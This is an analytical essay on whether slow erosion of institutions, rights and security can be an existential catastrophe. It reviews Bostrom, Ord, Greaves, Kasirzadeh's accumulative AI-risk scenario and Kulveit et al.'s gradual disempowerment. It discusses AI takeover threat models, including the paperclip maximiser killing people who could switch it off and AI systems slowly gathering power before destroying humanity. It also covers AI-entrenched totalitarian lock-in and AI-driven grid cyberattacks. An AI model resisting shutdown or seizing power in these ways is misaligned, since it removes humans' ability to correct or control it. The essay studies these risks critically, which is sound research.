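# Slow erosion of trust, rights and security as an existential risk, compared with sudden catastrophe

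## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and whether a slow decline can be one

An existential catastrophe is an outcome that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and an existential risk is the possibility of such an outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it has since spread from philosophy into research on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and artificial intelligence. Most of the cases people discuss are sudden, such as a nuclear war, an engineered virus or an artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control.

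A smaller literature covers slower harms. Technology can weaken courts, elections, privacy, the security of power grids and hospitals, and people's ability to tell a true report from a forged one. Each of these losses on its own is an ordinary political problem. Whether enough of them could add up to an existential catastrophe over decades depends in large part on evidence about particular technologies and institutions, but also on how "existential" is defined, which is less settled than the word's frequent use suggests.

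### The definitions

Bostrom began by classifying risks by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

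The neighbouring category, global but endurable, holds most of what people now call global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very grave worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Bostrom placed in this category a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, and a worldwide "dark age" of stifled culture, provided that it passes. The bar for an existential catastrophe is therefore high, and whether an event meets it depends on its effect on everyone who comes afterwards, not on how much people suffer during it.

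A decade later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the grid so that scope also covers time. A harm can be trans-generational, affecting many generations, or pan-generational, affecting all or almost all future generations. Only a pan-generational harm counts as existential, and only if it kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. If a surveillance state ruled the whole world for three hundred years and then collapsed, it would by this measure be a trans-generational disaster but not an existential catastrophe, even though ten or twelve generations would have lived under it.

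Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*, humanity could lose that potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. In a 2019 talk, Ord described collapse as "a world in ruins", where civilisation has fallen and nobody can ever rebuild it, and dystopia as "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules everyone and can keep itself going indefinitely. People survive in both worlds, but Ord classes them with extinction because they leave only a narrow range of bad futures and no way out.

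The two outcomes that matter for slow erosion are unrecoverable dystopia and unrecoverable collapse. A loss of rights would most plausibly lead to the first, and a loss of security and working infrastructure to the second.

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord borrowed the term from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for heart disease. His leading example is war between great powers, which could make several different catastrophes more likely.

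### Speed and permanence

How quickly a disaster unfolds is separate from whether it can be undone, and Bostrom's examples cover every combination. The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across could be quick and permanent. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be quick, but humanity would recover. A worldwide dark age could be slow but temporary. Evolutionary competition among our descendants might, over a very long time, permanently eliminate everything we now value.

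Greaves also imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the damage stops. Greaves suggests that one might add an explicit condition of permanence to the definition to exclude such cases, however large the harm.

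Bostrom's 2002 scheme gave speed some role. He divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a whimper, a civilisation develops in a direction that leads slowly but irrevocably to the loss of nearly everything of value. The erosion of trust and rights fits this category poorly, because whimpers happen to a posthuman civilisation, one that has already gone far beyond present human capacities. Bostrom's two worked examples, evolutionary competition and conquest by hostile aliens, do not involve courts or elections.

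The other classes include closer matches to slow erosion. A world government that uses advanced surveillance to make revolt impossible, and then stops technological progress, is a crunch, because human life continues but never reaches the posthuman stage. A repressive global regime that does reach that stage, but then realises only a tiny part of the good that was possible, is a shriek. Neither definition depends on speed. Either kind of regime could come to power through a week-long coup or eighty years of renewed emergency laws.

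By 2013 the scheme no longer classified catastrophes by speed. Its classes are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. They differ in where humanity stands in relation to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A slow process can therefore qualify under this account.

Ord looks like an exception. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes him as using "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad when added up. Ord adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, the point where we failed. Kasirzadeh, whose own hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms could accumulate until society collapses, takes this as an endorsement of the view that existential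 catastrophes are abrupt and large in scale.

Ord's definition can also be read more loosely, so that a slow process counts if it has a point of no return, even an undramatic one. If a society declines for sixty years and loses its last realistic chance of recovery in the forty-first, it failed in that year, even if nobody noticed at the time. Ord's world in chains fits this reading, because the lock-in makes it final and the decline beforehand can take any length of time. Kasirzadeh also quotes a passage from *The Precipice* that contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change, which Ord calls a gradual, continuous process, so he evidently did not rule out gradual causes.

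His wording excludes a decline that has no such point. Suppose the chance of recovery falls from 90% to 1% over fifty years, dropping only a little each year. No single year is decisive, but if the same fall in one afternoon would be a catastrophe, it would be strange to deny that this is one too. The exclusion looks more like an accident of phrasing than a considered view.

One of the definitions that Greaves examines gets round the difficulty by comparing two dates. It uses expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Write E₁ for the expected value at the earlier date, E₂ for the expected value at the later date, and Eₓ for what the earlier figure would have been if humanity had gone painlessly extinct at once. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two dates if

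E₁ − E₂ > α × (E₁ − Eₓ)

The bracket on the right is the whole value of humanity's future, measured as the value that extinction would remove, and α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% and 50% would both be reasonable choices for α.

Under this definition, a slow decline can be an existential catastrophe. Suppose α is 50%, extinction counts as zero, and the expected value of the future falls by 2% a year. No single year's loss comes close to the threshold, but the accumulated loss passes 50% in the thirty-fifth year. An existential catastrophe has then occurred between the start and that year, although it can't be dated to a particular day.

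However, expected value already takes account of what is likely to come. If institutions were bound to crumble on a fixed schedule, the expected value would be low from the moment the schedule became fixed. The catastrophe would happen then, and the crumbling itself would add nothing to the loss. For expected value to keep falling year after year, each year has to bring a setback that might have been avoided, such as the failure of a reform that could have passed. Greaves leans, without much confidence, towards a definition based on the evidence available to an observer, partly because it is hard to say which level of scientific description should supply the probabilities for the definition discussed here.

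An existential catastrophe does not have to be certain to be permanent, since some minute chance of recovery always remains. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. She argues that this chance does not stop it from being an existential catastrophe. If people did overthrow it, one could say that a catastrophe took place and that an equally enormous stroke of good fortune then reversed it.

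She also rejects the idea that humanity's potential is whatever it could achieve by following the best possible course of action, because in many of the scenarios people fear, nobody expects humanity to follow anything like the best course. This matters for erosion because the citizens of a decaying democracy could nearly always, in principle, organise and vote their way out. Hardly any political decline would therefore be existential if potential depended on what people could do, but many more would be candidates if it depended on what they are likely to do.

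An existential catastrophe can also happen without most people noticing. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows that it is permanent. Everyone else still hopes for liberation, which is rational given their evidence. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that if people later learn the truth, they are only finding out about a catastrophe that has already happened.

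### The dispute over widening the concept

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that researchers should look for slow declines that could qualify as existential catastrophes. They drew on disaster studies, which divides a disaster into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard. The number of people it kills depends on how well the buildings stand up (vulnerability) and how many people live near the fault (exposure). In their view, research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards, especially those with a single identifiable origin. But an existential outcome could also grow out of weaknesses in the way societies are arranged, through the interaction of processes that would look minor if studied separately. These are the boring apocalypses of the title. They also warn that a narrow concern with spectacular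 hazards limits the policies people consider and could even leave humanity more fragile.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called for the field to define its terms more precisely and allow for more than one view of a good future. They objected that its most influential approach rests on a techno-utopian ideal that most people do not share. Bostrom's classification supports their objection to a fair degree. His category of permanent stagnation includes "plateauing", where progress flattens out permanently at a level perhaps somewhat above today's. A free, peaceful and democratic world that stayed at that level for ever would count as an existential catastrophe, while three centuries of global surveillance followed by recovery would not. Bostrom acknowledges that the concept is partly evaluative and that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad all things considered.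 Still, anyone who cares chiefly about rights and self-government has reason to find this ranking odd.

The two complaints call for different remedies. Liu, Lauta and Maas are concerned with causes, and a reader can accept everything they say without changing Bostrom's account of the outcome, since more causes can lead to the same outcome. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to look beyond single hazards, but they dispute which outcomes should count as existential catastrophes. Readers can easily mistake an argument for considering more causes for an argument for lowering the threshold for catastrophe, and much of the resistance to a wider view of existential risk is resistance to lowering that threshold.

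That resistance starts from the purpose of the concept. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents it as an aid to setting priorities, because altruism is too scarce to spread thinly. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, at least 10¹⁶ human lives could still come. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Few social problems matter that much, which is why the rule can help set priorities. If every worrying trend (data breaches, polarisation, falling trust in newspapers) counts as an existential risk, each is given the weight of 10¹⁶ lives, and the ranking no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

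The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Existential risk is badly named* would narrow the concept by separating extinction risks from "stagnation risks", which destroy humanity's potential but leave people alive. It argues that most ethical and empirical views would give priority to preventing premature extinction. How much priority stagnation risks deserve is a separate question. A permanent dystopia would fall under stagnation, as would most of the outcomes slow erosion could lead to.

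Carelessly labelling slow declines as existential risks could distort priorities. But a particular erosion belongs in the ranking of existential risks if there is a sound argument that it has a real chance of ending in permanent dystopia.

A harder objection is that slow declines can often be reversed. Governments suspend civil liberties in wartime and often restore them afterwards. Companies rebuild after a hack, and legislatures rewrite the rules after a scandal. Bostrom says that anyone predicting permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war. He also argues that the longer stagnation has to last, the more likely something is to end it, leading either to maturity or to ruin. In the 2002 paper, he judged crunches much less probable than bangs, but he gave substantial probability to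 shrieks, which include a repressive global regime.

The historical record deserves more weight in this dispute than in arguments about extinction. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of its resilience, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction, and Bostrom warns against drawing the inference. People can live through a dystopia, however, so if earlier societies had regularly fallen into irreversible oppression, people today would be living under it. The long list of fallen tyrannies is therefore real evidence that political decline tends to be reversible. But those regimes had neighbours, exiles and a limited capacity to watch their own subjects, and people fear permanent totalitarianism because technology might remove those limits.

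Slow erosion also gives people time to learn. Bostrom's main practical lesson about existential risks was that trial and error cannot work, because there is no second attempt. A slow decline allows many attempts before the point of no return. This is a good reason for optimism about erosion, as long as people can see that point well in advance, which they cannot do in Greaves's secret lock-in.

### Erosion as a risk factor

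The last objection to widening the concept is that an existing term, "risk factor", already covers slow decline. Erosion can matter a great deal without being a catastrophe itself, because it can make one more likely. For example, a public that believes nothing it reads will respond badly to a pandemic, and a government that has lost its competent officials may miss the warning signs of a war.

A small calculation shows how much this could amount to. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any estimate. Let p be the chance of a sudden existential catastrophe in any one year, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is then

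1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If the annual risk p is 0.1%, the risk over a century is about 9.5%. If the erosion of institutions raises p to 0.3%, the risk over the century rises to about 26%. The erosion has then added more than 16 percentage points without directly killing anyone. Ord puts the total risk for the coming century at roughly one in six, though he does not expect every reader to share that figure. Spread evenly, it is a little under 0.2% a year, which lies between the two illustrative rates.

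An overnight jump from 0.1% to 0.3% is a crude model of slow decline. If the yearly chance instead climbs evenly from the lower figure to the higher one over the hundred years, the total risk is about 18%. If people notice the damage and fully repair it, so that twenty years at 0.3% are followed by eighty at 0.1%, the total is about 13%. The twenty bad years still add about three and a half percentage points to the century's risk. This weakens the argument from reversibility somewhat, because even erosion that is always repaired can be the reason a civilisation ends, if a catastrophe strikes before the repair is complete.

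So the idea of a risk factor covers a good deal, but not everything. In a world with no nuclear arsenals, engineered viruses or anything else that could end humanity suddenly, a factor that tripled the danger from such things would add no risk. An erosion that led by itself to a regime nobody could ever remove would still be a disaster in that world, even though there would be no other catastrophe for it to make more likely.

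Kasirzadeh's hypothesis falls somewhere between these cases. It requires a triggering event, but that event can be modest if the surrounding systems have already become fragile. If a shock of that size comes every few years and a healthy society absorbs it every time, it is misleading to call the shock the catastrophe and the erosion a mere factor, because the erosion determined the result.

None of this makes slow decline in general an existential risk. A slow decline can qualify, but not if people would recover from it, and anyone who thinks a given decline could be permanent still needs to explain, as Bostrom requires, why recovery would fail. That explanation should be sought in particular kinds of erosion, and four questions matter most. How bad is the worst outcome the erosion could lead to: extinction, the collapse of civilization, global dystopia, or a grave harm that people would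 eventually repair? What would make that outcome permanent, given that most societies in most periods have managed to repair themselves? Could the erosion cause it alone, or would it need an outside trigger? And could the people living through it see what was happening while they could still stop it?

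## Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating AI harms that end in collapse

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh works through a case of slow erosion that ends in collapse, and compares two hypotheses about existential risk from artificial intelligence. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risks from artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) are "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" from AI build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". People usually discuss these smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, discrimination and the loss of privacy, as problems of AI ethics.

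Read literally, the second hypothesis covers every AI existential risk, since it contains no "some" or "sometimes". Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on so broad a claim. Elsewhere in the paper she writes that these risks do not come exclusively from decisive events, so her main claim is that a second route exists. She also makes the much stronger claim that there is no inherent reason to think this route less plausible than the first, but she gives no probability for either.

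The accumulative hypothesis covers only declines that end in collapse. A society that slid into permanent subjection while its power stations and banks kept working would instead be closer to the slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes.

### Two routes to the same outcome

Her example of a sudden catastrophe is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised. Engineers give a superintelligent system the harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system can make more if nobody can switch it off and if it controls more material. Its best plan therefore includes killing the people who might switch it off and turning everything within reach, including their bodies, into paperclips, even though it has no malice towards them.

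Kasirzadeh contrasts the paperclip story with the accumulative route in three ways. First, the disturbance in the paperclip story has a single source, the superintelligence, whereas on the accumulative route many different AI systems each cause local disruptions. Second, a superintelligence could reach every important part of the global economy, but ordinary systems affect particular clusters of institutions, and the damage spreads through the links between clusters. Third, each gain in computing power helps the superintelligence to gain more, with nothing to hold it back, so events accelerate in one direction from the start. On the accumulative route, the disruptions interact over a long period, and society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

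These contrasts do not have to occur together. If every hospital in the world relied on the same AI model, and their staff slowly forgot how to work without it, the damage would be gradual but come from a single source. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be other routes besides her two, and mixed cases like this one are probably where to look for them.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions add up almost regardless of what anyone does afterwards. But nuclear arsenals are far smaller than they were in the 1980s, because governments chose to shrink them. The accumulative hypothesis depends on the harms from data breaches and deepfakes accumulating more like carbon dioxide than like warheads.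 Her diagram of the route zigzags to allow for local recoveries, but it trends towards greater fragility. She presents the diagram as purely illustrative, and the trend is an assumption.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

To make the hypothesis concrete, Kasirzadeh tells a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and household objects, including mirrors and refrigerators, exchange data over the internet. She doesn't have to prove every step of a thought experiment, but some steps have much better support than others, and the weakest ones come near the end, where the hypothesis depends on them most.

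In the scenario, forged images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Each successful manipulation makes the next one easier, and AI assistants keep adjusting how they influence people based on how people respond. Kasirzadeh supports this mechanism by citing research on recommender systems, including her own work on how such systems might tamper with their users. The research makes the mechanism credible, but it does not show that public debate would break down.

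Insecurity takes several forms. Criminals break into smart devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. People can no longer rely on private messages or official records, because forgeries look the same as genuine ones. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. For the pathogens, Kasirzadeh cites an experiment in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether machine learning could help design toxic agents resembling the nerve agent VX. That experiment involved chemicals rather than pathogens, and pathogens play no part in the collapse that follows.

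To show that the surveillance has precedents, Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece, the use of spyware against civil society groups in Poland, and research on self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe. In the scenario, such monitoring has spread through both democracies and authoritarian states by 2040. Most of the rights infringements result from it, as people lose their privacy, keep their opinions to themselves and face discriminatory profiling.

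It is less clear how any of this would make a society more likely to collapse. In Kasirzadeh's political argument, governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance until democratic institutions weaken. This could plausibly lead to oppression, but a government that watches everyone might also restore order faster after a disaster. Surveillance could instead slow the recovery if people refused to cooperate with officials they feared, but she would need to argue for that.

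The economic part of the scenario has the most precise numbers, and they are the least supported. In it, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, few new jobs have appeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, with separate technologies and competing digital currencies. Kasirzadeh cites economists on AI and employment elsewhere in the paper, but she does not derive these figures from their work.

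Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets that were already unstable collapse, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in healthcare and communications, which used to make only small errors, now make large ones. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

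Kasirzadeh cites research on power networks and financial markets to argue that a small failure can cascade, which gives some support to the step from the attack to wider disruption. She narrates most of what follows without arguing for it. She does not explain why grids on three continents would fail together, why riots would lead to wars, or why engineers would be unable to restore power in the following months and years. The story also ends before the outcome it is meant to illustrate. Recovery is extremely difficult by then and "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality", which describes an existential risk but not yet an existential catastrophe.

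Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path through a catastrophe into separate steps: AI has harmful effects in the real world, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. Judged step by step, the perfect storm scenario has reasonable evidence for harmful effects and some for their spread, but none for a failure of recovery.

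### Damage, repair and the size of the shock

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on repair. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 and AI harms remove 6 points every year.

If courts, engineers, regulators and voters together restore a fixed 5 points a year, resilience falls by a net 1 point a year. It reaches 40 after 60 years and zero after 100.

Now suppose instead that people repair more as things get worse, so that each year they restore a tenth of the resilience that is missing. If R stands for resilience, the yearly change is

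0.1 × (100 − R) − 6

and this equals zero when R is 40. Resilience drops quickly at first, then levels off at 40 and stays there indefinitely.

A third rule is closer to what Kasirzadeh describes, since she expects the capacity for self-correction to shrink as damage mounts. Under this rule, each year's repair equals 5% of the remaining resilience. The society loses 1 point in the first year, as it would under fixed repair, but its repairs get smaller every year and its resilience reaches zero in the 37th.

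| Year | Fixed repair of 5 points | Repair of a tenth of what is missing | Repair of 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 61 | 87 |
| 20 | 80 | 47 | 67 |
| 30 | 70 | 43 | 34 |
| 40 | 60 | 41 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The AI harms are identical in all three columns, so only the repair rule determines whether the society's resilience runs out. Early figures can also mislead, because after ten years the society that will never run out of resilience looks by far the worst of the three. Even a long and accurate record of AI incidents would therefore not show that damage was accumulating in the way the hypothesis requires. Researchers would also have to measure how institutions respond, and whether that response grows or shrinks as damage increases.

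The hypothesis also includes a triggering shock. Suppose that a shock destroys a society if it is larger than the society's remaining resilience. A shock of 50 would then destroy a society at 40, even if it had been stable at that level for centuries, but not a society at full strength. The society at 40 would survive a shock of 30, which would leave it with 10 points, and with repair of a tenth of what is missing it would recover to almost 30 within ten years. A second shock of 30 during that decade would still destroy it. With fixed repair, the first shock would be enough, because the remaining 10 points would run out in ten years without another shock. The safety of a society that has levelled off therefore depends on how large and how frequent the shocks are.

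Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumptions about repair, arguing that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that reinforces a risk but omit feedback that would restrain it. In his view, both describe a society that moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained for rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The European Union, for instance, may be better placed than the United States to support people who lose their jobs.

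Jedlička's charge is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh does mention corrective feedback, in a note on how to detect when it can no longer contain an escalating process. Her paper also includes resistance, but it mostly makes things worse. When citizens object to surveillance, governments increase it, and in 2040 crowds take to the streets only after the power has gone out. Before then, AI eliminates nearly four in ten jobs, and the only political response in the story is a universal basic income that falls short because of corporate and political opposition. Jedlička is right on this point, because it is hard to imagine any democracy losing that many jobs without the issue dominating several elections.

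But conflict does not necessarily repair the damage. One of his examples is the printing press, which helped to spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. He accepts that a government that suppresses an upheaval may emerge stronger, delaying change for decades or permanently fixing a society's path. Resistance can also fail. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discussing whether unrest over automation could lead to a ban on AI, observe that labour unrest has tended to delay automation rather than stop it, with the exception of New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol.

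In the model's terms, organised opposition could add to the yearly repair in some decades and to the yearly loss in others. Jedlička himself warns that societies that have corrected themselves so far may not manage it again, and he thinks the gradual scenarios could hold for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it leaves open whether a rougher path would end somewhere better.

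### Recovery and complexity

Kasirzadeh raises and answers two objections. The first is that no past collapse of a civilisation caused human extinction or was unrecoverable. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did.

This explains how a collapse could spread, but the objection was about whether it would last. COVID-19 is also an awkward example, because the world economy recovered from it and the connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines.

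A better version of her reply is that if every society collapsed at once, there would be no neighbours to help. When an earlier society collapsed, its neighbours usually carried on, and trade, migration or conquest could bring back much of what it had lost. Without them, recovery would be slower and less certain, though libraries, tools and skilled people would survive a blackout in large numbers, and most would probably survive a war too.

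In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "decisive" and "accumulative" as headings for the risks that arise as AI becomes part of social and economic systems, but in a footnote they call an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation extremely unlikely. Their accumulative risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, locked-in values and human dependence on AI. Locked-in values or concentrated power could become permanent without any collapse. If slow AI harms lead to an existential catastrophe, it may be more likely to involve a lasting loss of freedom than the collapse in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

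The other objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because acknowledging it makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story and helps people design monitoring for compounding effects and early warning signs.

Kasirzadeh is right that the objection does not refute her hypothesis, since a risk that is hard to estimate may still be large. But even a realistic model is useful only if people can learn from it what to measure and which readings should alarm them. For both, she relies on monitoring systems and computer simulations that researchers have yet to develop.

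### The missing thresholds

The accumulative hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, the points beyond which a modest shock would cause collapse. In a note, Kasirzadeh suggests that assessments of likelihood and impact, historical precedents, expert opinion and continual monitoring might help to set these thresholds, but she leaves the actual values to other work.

Later papers have partly addressed this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. One is a gradual loss of control over AI. The maps are flowcharts, and Chin deliberately does not present them as a quantitative model. They can show where someone might intervene, but not how close a society is to the point where intervention stops working. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between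 AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as a subtraction, but caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) does include a threshold, though on a much smaller scale than a civilisation. It models how adaptive capacity changes when AI assistance replaces exploration. Below a critical level of assistance, capacity can settle either at a high level or at zero, with an unstable point between them. If capacity falls below that point, it declines to zero, even though the high level is still possible in principle. Above the critical level of assistance, capacity collapses.

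The third repair rule in the illustration above behaves similarly if AI harms remove 4 points a year instead of 6. At full strength, the society can then repair 5 points a year, which is more than it loses, so it stays at 100. If its resilience falls below 80, it repairs less than it loses. A shock that lowered its resilience to 79 would therefore start a decline to zero that took about ninety years. After the first thirty years, resilience would still be about 76, and the yearly figures would look like those of a stable society that had suffered one bad year. This is the most worrying kind of threshold, because people could cross it decades before they had any reason to think they had. Neither set of equations can show whether real institutions have thresholds like this, so that question has to be settled with evidence.

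### What the distinction changes for policy

In their work on "AI survival stories", Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. AI progress might stop before the technology becomes dangerous, which they call a technical plateau. People might ban further development, which they call a cultural plateau. Engineers might succeed in aligning AI with human values, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that are not aligned.

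Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to argue that this model is incomplete. Under the model, humanity is safe if AI reaches a technical plateau. But AI too weak to seize control could still make society fragile if banks, armies and ministries all came to depend on it. She compares this with a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank manipulating the world economy. Banks run down their reserves over many years, and nothing appears wrong while they can still borrow from each other. For the same reason, she doubts that an accident would frighten governments into acting in time, since such a system may absorb every shock until it reaches its tipping point.

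Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model looks far enough ahead to include slow risks. If relatively weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, they would not say that the technology had reached a plateau, because it was powerful enough to cause extinction. This reply saves the model but makes the idea of a technical plateau much less useful to anyone deciding what to do now, because it would take centuries to find out whether humanity had really reached one. Cappelen and colleagues also observe that accumulative risks can end in extinction, and imagine AI systems that slowly gather power and then destroy humanity all at once. That case begins gradually and ends abruptly, so it fits neither of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses neatly.

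The two sides also disagree about the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should not choose policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that what the principle implies depends on how many decisions one considers together. One more AI system in a hospital adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, so the principle permits it, but all the AI systems in a society may together carry a serious risk, which would call for caution. The principle does not specify which to consider, and she expects politicians to choose the narrower view, given how they have handled climate change.

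Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics but think that an ideal version of the principle would eventually require a ban, for two reasons. First, each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and further development more likely, and a careful decision-maker would count this among the year's effects. Second, if the risk rises every year, it must at some point pass the level that the principle permits. The second argument works only if the risk does keep rising, and it could level off below the limit if repair grew with the damage, as in the middle column of the table. Even if the risk never levelled off, the argument would show that there is a right time to stop but not when that is, and Vredenburgh had already noted that the limit is likely to be vague.

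Kasirzadeh proposes a different kind of oversight for each type of risk. For decisive risks she recommends central control similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks she proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data, so that they could notice when disruptions in several sectors were together approaching a critical threshold. She argues that the people who assess social harms from AI currently work separately from those who assess catastrophic ones, and that risks falling between the two can grow unnoticed.

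The network would be worth having even if the accumulative hypothesis were false, because data breaches, fraud and unlawful surveillance do enough harm by themselves to justify monitoring them. Kasirzadeh also recommends that research give equal attention to the ways social harms might compound into existential threats, which is harder to defend. The right division of effort depends on how likely each route is and how much the research would help, so the existence of a second route isn't enough to justify an equal split.

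She models the network on the way financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. The comparison is useful because finance measures almost everything in money, yet Vredenburgh still describes its crises as the result of a gradual loss of resilience that nobody noticed or corrected. Since the last major crisis, central banks have relied more on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a specified shock. She thinks researchers should develop similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Some of these could be run before there is a general measure of resilience. For example, a hospital or a payments company could plan a day with its AI systems switched off to see whether the staff could still do the work.

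## Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of a slow loss of human influence

A society could pass all of these stress tests, with its hospitals and banks running well, while its people lost their say over how it was run. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the case again in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals each replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, without any rogue AI or plot, and together these choices make people matter less and less to the institutions around them.

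### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, at least much of the time. One reason is that people control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these institutions can't run without people. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs writers and readers. A ruler who starves the population also shrinks the treasury and the army, so even a ruler nobody can vote out has some reason to hold back. This protection is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it.

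AI could remove human influence one decision at a time. If software does a job as well as a person for less money, a company that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't. A general who relies on drones doesn't have to worry that conscripts will refuse to fire on a crowd. The spread of harmful cultural ideas has always been limited because communities that adopted ruinous beliefs tended to become poorer or die out, taking the beliefs with them. Once AI can keep an economy going and produce most of what people read and watch, such ideas could spread without that limit.

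Losses in one area then cause losses in the others. People with less income spend less and fund fewer campaigns, so companies and politicians give them less attention. Politicians who depend on AI companies for revenue have reason to write laws that speed up automation. Books, videos and AI companions can make the process seem sensible or even admirable. In a later exchange with a critic, one co-author singled out this last danger, that people come to believe they should hand power to AI as fully and as fast as possible.

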